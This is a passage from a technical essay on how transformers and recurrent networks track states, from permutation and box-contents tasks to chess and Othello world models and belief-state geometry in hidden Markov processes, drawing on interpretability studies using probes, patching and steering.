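Each level includes the ones above it in the table. Counters belong to the soluble level, and so does shuffling three objects, although it involves exchanges. Shuffling five objects belongs to the general level.

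The limits of transformers depend on the precision of their arithmetic. If the precision is fixed, an ordinary transformer can handle the r-trivial level and, under some rounding rules, a few aperiodic tasks. An idealised transformer whose precision grows with the logarithm of sequence length, and whose heads average evenly over the best-matching positions, can handle exactly the soluble tasks, again assuming that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. These results concern a single network that must work for sequences of every length, so they don't contradict Li and colleagues' success with five objects and 100 shuffles.

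*DeltaNet*, a recurrent network, can in principle go further. It stores its state in a matrix H, and each input changes the state according to

H′ = (I − βkkᵀ)H + βkvᵀ,

where I leaves H unchanged, k is a vector of length 1, v is new information, and the network calculates β, k and v from the input. If k = (1, −1)/√2 and v = 0, then β = 2 exchanges the first two rows of H, while β = 1 replaces both rows with their average. An averaged pair cannot be told apart again, so a network that has to exchange values needs β to exceed 1. The original DeltaNet did not allow this. Permitting values up to 2 allows the factor 1 − β, an eigenvalue of the matrix in brackets, to be negative.

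In *Learning State-Tracking from Code using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) tested the two versions of DeltaNet on shuffles written as Python code. Each command rearranged the values of several variables, and occasional print statements revealed part of the result. They trained both versions and a transformer, each with 280 million parameters, on up to 64 commands with five variables. Only the DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned the task reliably, and it still worked on longer sequences in all five training runs.

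The transformer's failure is compatible with Li and colleagues' results, because their networks received the correct order after every shuffle during training. When Siems and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained transformer, its accuracy fell quickly as the print statements, which provide this kind of information, became less frequent.

They also found that head 3 in layer 12 of the successful DeltaNet was the only head that consistently set β close to 2. When they scaled β down to at most 1 in that layer, one head at a time, only the change to head 3 reduced the network's accuracy. This is a functional explanation in which head 3 makes the exchanges possible.

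DeltaNet's equations define the state after the fourth command in terms of the state after the third, so they match the arrows of the transition table. But its updates are also associative, so a computer can combine them in blocks to process a long sequence faster. Even in DeltaNet, the hardware may do the work in a different order from that of the states.

#### Theory and training

StateBench, the benchmark for the four levels, uses sequences of 8 to 64,000 assignments. The networks tested had 275 million parameters and were trained on sequences of up to 256 assignments. Transformers learned the r-trivial and aperiodic tasks at those lengths but were imperfect on longer sequences, and they did not fully learn the general task even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet, a version that can also gradually erase its state, remained accurate on the first three levels up to 64,000 assignments.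 On the general task, the version with negative eigenvalues worked up to about ten times the training length, although in theory it can handle any length, so an architecture that can implement a table may still not learn it.

The version without negative eigenvalues did better than expected, succeeding on the soluble tasks. An earlier proof had seemed to show that such a network couldn't even tell whether a sequence's length is odd or even, but the proof assumed exact arithmetic, and real computers round numbers. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark* includes a construction in which rounding makes the state alternate between two values, although it doesn't establish that the trained networks used this method. Rounding, a hardware detail that state tables and lists of functions normally leave out, can therefore affect which tables a network can realise.

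Four commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did well on the r-trivial and aperiodic tasks without special training. On the two harder levels, their accuracy fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). These scores don't show how the models attempted the tasks. Liu and colleagues found that transformers trained to write down intermediate states can learn to work step by step. A model that does this computes the fourth state from its written record of the third, so overwriting that record should change the answer.

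### What the table predicts and what it leaves to the circuit

For a network that has learned to track shuffles, the transition table predicts the correct answer to every sequence within its range. The prediction is the same whether the network is sequential, associative or parity-associative.

Predicting the effects of interventions inside the network requires knowing the circuit. In the test from the first section, an experimenter swaps activations between two moments in the same state. In the four-shuffle example, the first pair of shuffles turns ABC into CBA, and the second pair rotates that to ACB. In another run, the first pair might leave ABC unchanged and the second might swap the last two places, also giving ACB. Both runs end in the same state, so judging by the table, swapping their activations at position 4 should make no difference.

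That is correct after layer 2, because both runs have stored the final order by then. After layer 1, position 4 contains only the combined effect of the last two shuffles. If the experimenter copies this from the second run into the first, layer 2 swaps the last two places of CBA and gives CAB, which is wrong. A researcher who knew only the table might conclude from this failure that the network doesn't track the order at all, while one who knew the circuit would predict CAB and repeat the test after layer 2.

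## Language models asked what is in each box

Li and colleagues trained networks specifically to track shuffles. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), Tang, Zhao and colleagues gave existing language models a similar task in ordinary English. A short prompt of this kind might be:

> The key is in Box 0, the lamp is in Box 1, the coin and the map are in Box 2. Put the ring into Box 1. Remove the coin from Box 2. Move the key in Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the

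A correct answer names the lamp, the ring and the key, in any order. The real prompts had seven boxes, with up to three objects in each, and up to twelve operations.

A state of this world specifies where every object is. There were 100 possible objects, each in one of seven boxes or in none. Ignoring the limit of three per box, that gives 8¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to write out in a table. But the transition rule is short. "Put" and "move" place an object in the box they name last, and "remove" leaves it in no box. If every operation is valid, an object's location depends only on the last sentence that mentions it, so a model could answer questions about boxes without working out any of the intermediate states. A shuffle is different because the new order depends on the old one.

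The three models were Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B (the last number is the parameter count in billions). They are weak by the standards of late 2026, and they often failed. When one operation affected a box, Llama gave the box's exact contents 29% of the time, or 91% if the prompt included two solved examples. With seven operations and the same examples, it scored 57%. CodeLlama, which Tang and colleagues used for most of their experiments, scored only 13% on non-empty boxes after one operation. For most of their work on its circuits, they kept only prompts where the first object it named was correct, so their explanation is mainly about how the model gets that first object right.

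### Every box, or only the one in question

A model might update a record of all the boxes as it reads, like someone following the transition rule, or it might gather information about a single box once the prompt names it. In the second case, it could still track that box's successive contents from one layer to the next, or combine all the relevant sentences at once.

Tang and colleagues trained probes on the activations at the final word, "the". One set predicted where each object was, and another predicted only whether each object was in the box in question. They scored the probes only on objects mentioned in the prompt, to avoid giving credit for objects that never came up. In CodeLlama, the probes for every object's location stayed below 0.3, where chance was about 0.12. The probes for one box reached about 0.9, where chance was about 0.5.

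The second figure makes the probes look better than they are. Tang and colleagues also trained similar probes at the box numbers in the earlier sentences, and these scored 88%, almost the same. But only 13% of the objects that these probes placed in a box were really there, and the probes found only 29% of the objects that were in a box. At the final word, the figures were 57% and 63%. Probes can read the contents of the box much better at the end of the prompt, but they still make many errors.

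The probes also gave no evidence that the model works through a box's history layer by layer. If it did, the box's earlier contents should be easiest to read in earlier layers. Instead, they were easiest to read in about the same layers as the final contents, and the probes read them less accurately than the final contents. This would be expected if the probes were only detecting objects that the earlier and final contents share. Tang and colleagues suspect that their models differ from Li and colleagues' networks because the operations name the objects they affect. This seems plausible, since the last mention of an object is then enough to locate it.

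A linear probe can miss information that a network stores in another form, so the network may still have a record of all the boxes. But given these results, an analyst can't infer such a record from correct answers alone.

### How the model puts an object in a box

To find the circuit for "put", Tang and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that follows the influence of one component on another. They found four groups of attention heads in CodeLlama. In the prompt above, the groups would connect the ring to Box 1 as follows:

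- Group D, in early layers, acts at the "1" in "Put the ring into Box 1" and ties the object to the box.
- Group C acts at the "1" in the final sentence. It attends to the earlier "1" and picks up the object's position in the text.
- Group B acts at the final "the" and passes this position on.
- Group A, in later layers, attends to the object at that position and makes the model more likely to name it.

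A similar circuit handles objects from the opening description, such as the lamp. The two circuits share many heads in groups A and B, but very few in C and D. Yet when Tang and colleagues swapped one group at a time between the circuits, swapping group D preserved accuracy best. The D heads perform the same function in both circuits although they are mostly different heads, so even a single network can implement one function in two ways.

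### A tag that removes an object everywhere

Removal is harder to study because success means a word doesn't appear. Tang and colleagues compared how highly the model ranked an object when the prompt did and didn't include a sentence removing it. The removed object fell behind the other objects in the prompt. It also fell, though by less, when the question was about a different box.

They then trained probes to distinguish whether an object had never been in a given box, was in it, or had been removed from it. In a sentence such as "Remove the coin from Box 2", the probes could detect the removal at both "coin" and "2", and more accurately at "2". To test which signal the model used, the researchers erased the directions in the activations that the probes relied on. Erasing them at "coin" brought the coin back into the model's answer without changing the other contents, but erasing them at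 "2" did not bring it back. The model was therefore using the signal at "coin", which marks the object as removed without specifying the box, even though the probes detected that signal less accurately.

In the original prompts this works, because no two boxes hold the same kind of object. But consider this prompt:

> The pen is in Box 0, the jug and the pen are in Box 3. Remove the pen from Box 0. Box 3 contains the

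Someone who updates the state would treat Box 0 as empty and Box 3 as unchanged, so they would answer the jug and the pen. Under the tag mechanism, the removal sentence marks "pen" as removed, which makes both pens less likely answers, so the model names only the jug. Tang and colleagues predicted failures in three such situations and tested each with 300 prompts. The last two columns show how often each model wrongly left out the object.

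| Situation | True answer | Answer with a global tag | CodeLlama | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pens in Boxes 0 and 3, one removed from Box 0 | Box 3: jug, pen | Jug | 56% | 27% |
| Hat in Box 3, "removed" from Box 0 | Box 3: hat | No hat | 84% | 49% |
| Cup removed from Box 1, then put in Box 0 with a spoon | Box 0: spoon, cup | Spoon | 62% | 1% |

The hat is the least convincing case, because a sensible reader might decide that the writer had confused the boxes. The cup is more informative, because a tag that ignores the order of events should suppress it, and in Llama this almost never happened. Llama's results look more like those of a rule that follows the last mention of each object. Such a rule would get the cup right, but it would get the pen and the hat wrong every time. Llama didn't always do so, so the rule can't be the whole mechanism.

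Erasing the tag in a single layer partly repaired the failures. In CodeLlama, it brought back the pen in 73% of the failed prompts, the hat in 66% and the cup in 24%. The cup is harder because the model also has to register that "put" came after "remove", and erasing a tag doesn't supply that. Tang and colleagues also looked for the heads that turn the tag into a lower ranking but did not find them.

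The transition rule for boxes predicts none of these errors. A different state-transition explanation could predict them if it gave each object a "removed" marker that switches on and never switches off. But that explanation would be a transition table for the network's own states, and the researchers discovered the marker by looking inside the network.

### Swapping without updating

Some operations move objects without naming them. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026), Oh and Demberg tested four Gemma and Llama models on prompts in which Box R holds a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The prompt then swaps the contents of R and S, and the model has to say what is in R. The correct answer is the sock, but the prompt last mentioned the sock as being in S.

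Let c(k) be the original contents of box k, and let ρ swap R and S. A model can compute the new contents of every box, c∘ρ, and then look up R. Alternatively, it can compute ρ(R) = S only after the question is asked, and then look up c(S). Both methods return the sock, because (c∘ρ)(R) = c(ρ(R)).

The patching results supported the second method. Information about the sock went straight from its original mention to the answer, without passing through an updated record for Box R. Patching the colon just before the answer also had a stronger effect than patching the full stop after the swap. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to choose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size. One group of these heads worked as a pointer to the right position in the text.

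Similar circuits appeared in the other models, but the Gemma and Llama heads differed in how they matched a question to a position. The main experiments used only one swap, so they can't show how a model would handle a long series of swaps. The model would have to apply them in reverse order to trace a box back to its original contents.

### When the model writes each state down

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice called *chain of thought*. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to do this on three tasks with 60 states each, including addition modulo 60 and the even rearrangements of five objects. The prompt lists all the inputs, m₁ to mₙ, and the network then writes the states q₁, q₂ and so on, one at a time.

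Activation patching showed that two sets of neurons did most of the computation. Neurons in the first layer encoded the current input, mᵢ, and neurons in the last few layers produced the next state. Attention heads carried the input to the position of the latest written state.

There are 60 × 60 = 3,600 pairs of input and previous state, and 60 of these pairs lead to each next state. Zhang and colleagues checked whether a neuron was active mainly for the pairs that lead to one particular state. They could assign 90.0% of the neurons in the last layer to a state in this way, 79.6% in the layer before and 38.7% in the one before that. They also compared the sets of active neurons, N and N′, for two different pairs by calculating

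|N ∩ N′| / |N ∪ N′|.

This overlap was close to 1 when both pairs led to the same state and close to 0 when they led to different states. The functional and state-transition explanations fit together unusually well here because groups of neurons correspond to entries in the transition table.

Zhang and colleagues falsified the written states to see whether they matter. Falsifying an earlier state made almost no difference, but falsifying the latest one reduced the accuracy of the next state to 0.017. Random answers would score about the same with 60 states, so this result doesn't show whether the network gave the correct successor of the false state or broke down. The evidence from the neurons makes it seem more likely that the network gave the correct successor. A simple check would be to compare its answers with the successors of the false states.

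Writing down a state can make it a cause of the next one. As with the shuffles, a chain of dependent steps within a single pass can't be longer than the number of layers. A written state is fed back in at the first layer, so the whole network is available for the next step, and the easiest way to find q₄ is to read q₃ and apply m₄.

But the network doesn't have to rely on what it has written. After Zhang and colleagues trained it on records with false states, it produced the correct next state 89.6% of the time even when the state written just before was false. Probes could then detect the true previous state in its activations. How much a written state influences the next one therefore depends on training.

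The network also failed on longer sequences. After training on sequences of up to 20 inputs, it got 99% right at length 20, 87% at 22, 24% at 24 and none at 30.

Tang and colleagues suggest another reason why written steps help with the boxes. The signal at the box number, which ties a removal to a box, fades as more operations follow. Writing intermediate results shortens the text over which the signal has to last.

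### Judging a model by its outputs

Other researchers have tested, without looking inside a model, whether it has learned a state table. A common test checks whether the model's next move is legal, but a model that has learned almost nothing can pass. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Connect-4 board with seven columns and 1,000 rows, on which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

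They based two better measures on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which defines states by the continuations they allow. *Compression* concerns two histories that lead to the same state. The model should accept the same continuations after both. *Distinction* concerns histories s₁ and s₂ that lead to different states. Let B be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from the first state but not from the second, and let M(s) be the continuations that the model accepts after history s. The recall is

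|B ∩ (M(s₁) \ M(s₂))| / |B|,

the proportion of real differences that the model gets right. The precision is the proportion of the model's own differences that are real. In practice, a model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They also tested two existing models of the board game Othello, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games.

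| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Random routes | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Championship Othello | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic Othello | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Both route models did very well on older tests. Nearly all their next turns were legal, and a probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The compression test is strict, since one discrepancy in 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure. The model trained on random routes scored 100% when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn. The probability threshold also makes low scores harder to interpret for models trained on good routes or good games, because such a model may give a legal move a tiny probability just because the move is bad.

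Detours suggest that the failures are nonetheless real. When the researchers replaced 1% of turns with other legal ones, the share of valid journeys from the model trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% replaced, it fell to 8%. For the model trained on random routes, 97% of journeys were still valid with half the turns replaced. The championship Othello model also failed quickly after unexpected moves, but the synthetic one hardly failed at all.

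#### Learning something new about the same states

A fixed model's outputs don't show what it would do with a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models on small sets of examples in which each state had a random label, 0 or 1. If a model's learning follows the states, the model should give the same label to two new histories that lead to the same state. Over many such sets, it should not consistently give the same label to histories that lead to different states.

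One transformer learned to predict the orbits of planets almost perfectly. But after it was fine-tuned to predict the forces on them, its predictions followed a strange formula instead of Newton's law, and the formula changed with each sample of solar systems. In Othello, a pretrained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, no better than an untrained one (0.71), and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, worse than the untrained one (0.84).

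The models tended to group together boards with the same legal next moves. In the terms of Hartmanis and Stearns, the transitions don't generally respect this partition, since two boards with the same legal moves now can have different ones after the next move. A model that used only these groups would soon make mistakes. So the result shows that fine-tuning didn't use the rest of the board, not that the model lacks it. This is also compatible with the synthetic Othello model's high scores in 2024 on the game it had already learned.

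The training objective may affect how similar a model's activations are. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that models trained to predict several steps ahead have more similar activations for different routes that reach the same position with the same goal.

#### Boards inside the network

Othello models became well known because of evidence from their activations. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) altered the activations until a probe read a different piece on one square, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a simpler intervention, adding a vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations. Both interventions test whether the model uses the board state, but they don't show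 how it computes the board state. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the board even in a one-layer model, which has too few layers to update the board move by move.

Results from chess models are less encouraging. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 models and tested each against a program that chose legal moves to make an illegal reply as likely as possible. The program got every model to make illegal moves. The models trained on the most games made legal moves more than 99.7% of the time in ordinary tests, yet the program forced an illegal move in 97% of games against one of them, which was trained on ten million random games. A model trained on 16 million human games did better, failing in just under 40% of games that began with familiar openings, but it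 failed in 86% of games that began with 60 random legal moves.

Small errors in a state can have large effects over a long game. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) proposes comparing the legal moves on the board a model describes with those on the true board. If each move that is legal on the true board has probability p of also being legal on the described board, and the steps are independent, then all m moves in a series are legal on the described board with probability pᵐ. At p = 0.98, the probability for a series of 50 moves is only about 36%.

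Balogh and Jelasity also trained probes to read the board from the network's activations. Attacking the probe's accuracy was a poor way to cause illegal moves. When this attack did succeed against the models with the most training data, the move was usually also illegal on the board the probe decoded. But these probes used the last layer, where the network may already have selected its move. A representation of the board in an earlier layer could still have influenced that selection, so this evidence doesn't contradict the results of the Othello interventions.

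#### What a pass reveals about the parts

A model that passes the compression and distinction tests behaves like the smallest automaton for its task, at least on the histories researchers tried. If it is a recurrent network, its activations must keep that automaton's states distinct, though not in any particular units.

Even that much doesn't follow for a transformer. It can look back at the whole history at every step, so it needn't store the current state before a question makes it relevant. A model that updated every box after each sentence and one that searched the text when asked could both get perfect scores. To tell these methods apart, Oh and Demberg had to patch activations between the swap and the answer.

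The test fails if two histories lead to the same state and the model continues them differently. Something else about the histories must then be affecting its output, though the test doesn't locate the component responsible. In the box task, wrong answers about a second pen would show that removal was going wrong, but Tang and colleagues had to erase the signals at "pen" and at the box number separately to find out which one the model was using.

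## Transformers trained on hidden Markov processes

A prompt about boxes lists every operation, so a reader can work out what is in each box. Other sequences contain only clues to the underlying state, including those produced by the hidden Markov models that Torre and colleagues' recurrent networks imitated. An observer who sees only the symbols can't be sure of the hidden state, but can calculate how probable each state is. These probabilities are the observer's *belief state*.

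### Updating a belief

Suppose a process has two hidden states and keeps its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. It produces the symbol A with probability 0.8 in state 1 and 0.3 in state 2, and otherwise produces B. An observer who initially assigns each state probability 0.5 sees an A.

1. The observer multiplies the probability of each state by the probability of an A in that state, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.
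2. Dividing both by their total, 0.55, gives the new belief: 0.727 for state 1 and 0.273 for state 2.
3. The process may now change state. The probability of state 1 at the next step is 0.9 × 0.727 + 0.1 × 0.273 = 0.682, which leaves 0.318 for state 2.

The observer therefore expects another A with probability 0.682 × 0.8 + 0.318 × 0.3 = 0.641. Seeing an A would raise the belief in state 1 to 0.851, and seeing a B would lower it to 0.380.

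One formula covers all three steps. Let η be the row of probabilities before the symbol x, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i produces x and moves to state j. Then

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the entries in the numerator.

The belief update is a transition function because each belief has exactly one successor for each symbol, even though the process itself moves at random. There are many more beliefs than hidden states. This process has two hidden states, but sequences of ten symbols can lead to as many as 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different beliefs.

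A belief also contains more than a prediction of the next symbol. Suppose a process repeatedly emits a 0, a 1 and a random bit, in that order. An observer who has seen no symbols thinks the next one is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An observer who knows that the random bit comes next makes the same prediction, but also knows that a 0 and then a 1 will follow it.

### Process, observer and network

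A claim that a network "has three states" could be about any of three things.

| | A state is | What determines the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Process | One of the hidden states | The current state and chance |
| Observer | A probability for each hidden state | The current belief and the next symbol |
| Transformer | The activations at one position | All the symbols so far, layer by layer |

A network's activations can at best match an ideal observer's belief about the hidden state, because the state can't be reliably determined from the symbols. Even if a transformer's activations match that belief, it may not have computed each belief from the previous one.

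*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) defines when one can consistently interpret a machine's states as beliefs, and points out that one machine may have several such interpretations. One of its examples is a counter that stores how many more times one observation has occurred than another, such as heads than tails. We can interpret the counter as working out whether a coin lands heads 60% or 40% of the time. A count of 2 then means a probability of 0.69 that the coin favours heads. If the two possibilities are 70% and 30% instead, the same count means 0.84, and the counter's transitions fit both interpretations equally well. Fewer interpretations fit a trained transformer, because its predictions must also fit the beliefs.

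### A fractal in the activations

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) looked for belief states in small transformers trained on hidden Markov processes. One of these processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the resulting state's own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

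Since the three probabilities in a belief add up to 1, we can draw each belief as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The beliefs after every possible sequence form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller versions of itself. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter, without giving it any information about hidden states. They then used linear regression to find the matrix W and the constants c that best predict the belief b from the 64 activations a at a position:

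b ≈ Wa + c.

The predicted points formed the same fractal, which emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when the researchers fitted the regression on 20% of the sequences and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so a regression can't produce the fractal from arbitrary data.

The Mess3 result is less surprising than the picture suggests. In this process, a linear formula converts the belief into the probabilities of the next three letters, and another converts them back. Any network that predicts the letters well must therefore contain enough information to recover the beliefs, though not necessarily in a form that a linear probe can read.

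Their other process produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It is a better test because many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next bit. Shai and colleagues found that the distances between beliefs in the network's activations closely matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95). They matched the distances between next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). So the activations distinguished beliefs that differ only in what they imply about later bits.

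These beliefs appeared only in the activations of all the layers together, not in the last layer or any other single layer. This makes sense for a transformer, because the last layer only has to produce the next prediction, and later positions can get the other information from earlier layers.

Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the network contains a circuit for updating beliefs. They also mention a hand-built transformer for the three-bit process that predicts perfectly, but whose activations don't represent the beliefs linearly. A correct belief-state description of a network's behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee that its activations contain the fractal or its equivalent.

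#### Other architectures and longer training

*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) continued this work and found nearly the same geometry in transformers and three kinds of recurrent network, which is good evidence that the belief states are multiply realisable. Networks with random weights fitted this geometry badly.

They also trained networks on processes that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can produce. A single quantum bit could generate one of these processes, though the networks themselves are ordinary and the quantum description is just a compact way to calculate the probabilities. The activations matched beliefs under the compact description almost perfectly, and a conventional approximation based on the last three symbols much less well. The finding therefore concerns the information the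 past gives about the future, and hidden states are one way to describe it. Even for Mess3, infinitely many hidden Markov models would generate the same sequences, and Shai and colleagues expect networks to match the smallest.

Longer training does not seem to make the match perfect. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long as in the original study, and the belief probe's error kept falling. But in one run a hundred times as long, the error eventually rose and then seemed to level off. A transformer of finite size can't calculate the exact beliefs, so the network may have been approaching something slightly different from them.

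#### Reading beliefs and changing them

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether the original Mess3 network uses the beliefs that a probe can read. They calculated the smallest change to the activations that would make the probe read a chosen belief, made that change, and compared the network's output with the prediction that follows from that belief.

Ordinary regression, the method in the 2024 paper, read the beliefs almost perfectly, but steering with it hardly affected the output. The mean squared error after steering was 0.214. *Ridge regression*, which penalises large weights, read the beliefs about forty times less accurately, yet steering with it left an error of only 0.002. (They chose the size of the penalty by how well the steering worked.)

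The reason is that a probe gives each independent direction in the activations the weight

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the direction's covariance with the belief, σ² is its variance, λ is the penalty and n is the number of examples. Suppose one direction has variance 4 and covariance 1, while another has variance 0.000001 and covariance 0.00001. Without a penalty their weights are 0.25 and 10, so the probe depends mostly on a direction that barely varies. If λ/n is 0.01, the weights become 0.249 and 0.001. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with almost no variance accounted for over 90% of the ordinary probe's squared weights.

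So the network's output does depend on a plane of activations that represents beliefs, although the original probe identified its direction poorly. But Emneby and colleagues changed the activations after the last layer, where the only remaining step is to turn them into a prediction, so their test doesn't show how the network computed the belief.

### What attention can add up

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, tackled that question with one-layer transformers. When an observer updates step by step, the effect of a symbol depends on the belief before it. A second A in a row changes the belief less than the first did. An attention head in the first layer can't work like this, because no earlier layer has computed a belief for it to use. At position d, the head adds to the activations

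Σ A(d, s) v(s),

where the sum runs over the positions s up to d. The vector v(s) depends only on the symbol at s and its position, and the weight A(d, s) can't be negative.

Piotrowski and colleagues therefore changed the equation for updating. Let π be the probabilities of the hidden states before any evidence. For each symbol, one can work out what it would imply about the current state if it were the only symbol anyone had seen. The *constrained belief* starts from π and adds up these separate corrections:

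π + Σ [Pr(current state | symbol at s) − π].

In the two-state example, π is even odds, and an A raises the probability of state 1 by 0.227. One step later the process may have changed state, so the same A is worth only 0.682 − 0.5 = 0.182. Each further step multiplies its value by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. For short sequences, the two methods give these values for state 1:

| Symbols | Step by step | Separate corrections |
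|---|---|---|
| A | 0.727 | 0.727 |
| A, B | 0.380 | 0.404 |
| B, A | 0.506 | 0.505 |
| A, A | 0.851 | 0.909 |
| A, A, A | 0.905 | 1.055 |

The sum is a good approximation when the evidence is mixed. When the symbols agree, it overcounts the evidence, and after three As it is no longer a valid probability. A later part of the network has to correct it.

#### Predictions about the heads

For Mess3, let m be the probability of moving to each of the other two states. If a symbol raises the probability of one state, it lowers the combined probability of the other two by the same amount. After one step, the first state keeps 1 − 2m of its increase but loses another m of it because less probability flows in from the other two. Each step therefore multiplies the increase by 1 − 3m, so attention to a symbol n positions back should be proportional to (1 − 3m)ⁿ, whatever the symbol is. If m is 0.15,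 each further position back multiplies the weight by 0.55. The vectors v(s) for any one symbol should all point in the same direction, towards that symbol's corner of the triangle.

If m is more than a third, 1 − 3m is negative. At m = 0.5 the process always leaves its current state, so an A is evidence for A's state now, against it one step later, and weakly for it two steps later. The corrections should be in the ratio 1, −0.5, 0.25 and so on. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't produce these alternating signs. Two heads can produce them if one attends to positions at even distances and the other attends to those at odd distances and adds vectors that point the opposite way.

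The trained transformers largely matched these predictions. When m was above a third, networks with one head predicted worse and had an incomplete version of the belief geometry. Networks with two heads developed the alternating pattern. Just after attention, the activations formed a fractal that looked like the constrained beliefs and quite unlike the true ones. The next component, a small network that works on each position separately, stretched and compressed this fractal into the belief geometry.

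Piotrowski and colleagues had noticed how fast attention decays before they built their theory around it, so the match on decay isn't an independent test. The second head is stronger evidence, since the need for it follows from the sign of one number in the process. The theory gives the wrong sign for the symbols' initial vectors at the first two positions, and it has no formula for how the last component turns one fractal into the other. It fits best when each state produces its own symbol between 20% and 60% of the time, but the figure in the original Mess3 experiment was 85%.

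Even so, the state-transition and functional explanations constrain each other here more than in the earlier cases. The drinks machine's table didn't determine its parts, because an engineer could build it from anything. Piotrowski and colleagues already knew that their network contained attention heads, and what a head can compute. Given this, the process's transition probabilities largely determine what the heads must do. They explain, for example, why attention decays by a factor of 0.55 per position instead of 0.7, which the attention pattern alone can't explain. The heads, in turn, explain an intermediate fractal that the belief states alone give no reason to expect, since an observer updating step by step would not pass through it.

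#### The same circuit in other words

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, also trained a one-layer, one-head transformer on a process with three hidden states, but described the transformer without referring to beliefs. They say that attention gathers a record of the last few symbols, and the output weights apply the best linear formula for predicting the next symbol from that record. The learned weights were very close to the theoretical ones for a window of eight symbols.

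The two explanations conflict less than they seem to. A sum of separate corrections is a linear function of the recent symbols. If each correction shrinks by a factor of 0.55 per step, symbols more than eight places back contribute less than 1% of what the latest one does, so leaving them out makes almost no difference. Attention has much the same role in both explanations, but they differ on what follows it. Piotrowski and colleagues hold that a non-linear step then turns the sum into a belief, while Dai and colleagues hold that a linear formula is enough. The experiments used different processes, so both may be right.

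A network's errors on long sequences don't reveal its method either. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that small transformers matched the exact uncertainty of an ideal observer on sequences of 20 symbols, the length used in training. At 30 and 50 symbols the error grew smoothly, with no jump at the training length. The paper cites this as evidence of a recursive algorithm that works the same way at every position. But a non-recursive sum with decaying weights also works the same way at every position.

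### A belief in five parts

In *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), the same group tested whether a network's belief state divides into parts when the process does. They ran five independent processes together, each with a three-dimensional description, and gave every combination of outputs its own symbol. The network received 432 symbols, with nothing to indicate that each stood for five separate outputs.

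Describing a belief about the joint state of all five three-state processes takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers. Five separate beliefs take only two numbers each, or 10 in total, and contain the same information as long as the processes remain independent given the symbols. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations. The activations represented each process in its own plane, and the five planes were nearly at right angles to one another.

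The researchers then replaced some symbols with random ones. An observer who suspects that a symbol is random has to discount its evidence about all five processes at once, so the five beliefs now depend on each other, and tracking them separately loses information. The networks still began with about 10 dimensions, and the noisier the symbols, the more dimensions they added later.

This resembles Hartmanis and Stearns's division of a state table into independent parts, except that the network learned the division during training. But the parts are planes in activation space, and one attention head might well update several of them. The experiment only measured how the activations vary. To show that the planes are also functional components, someone would have to change the belief represented in one plane and check that the predictions about the other four processes stay the same.

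### When four states are justified

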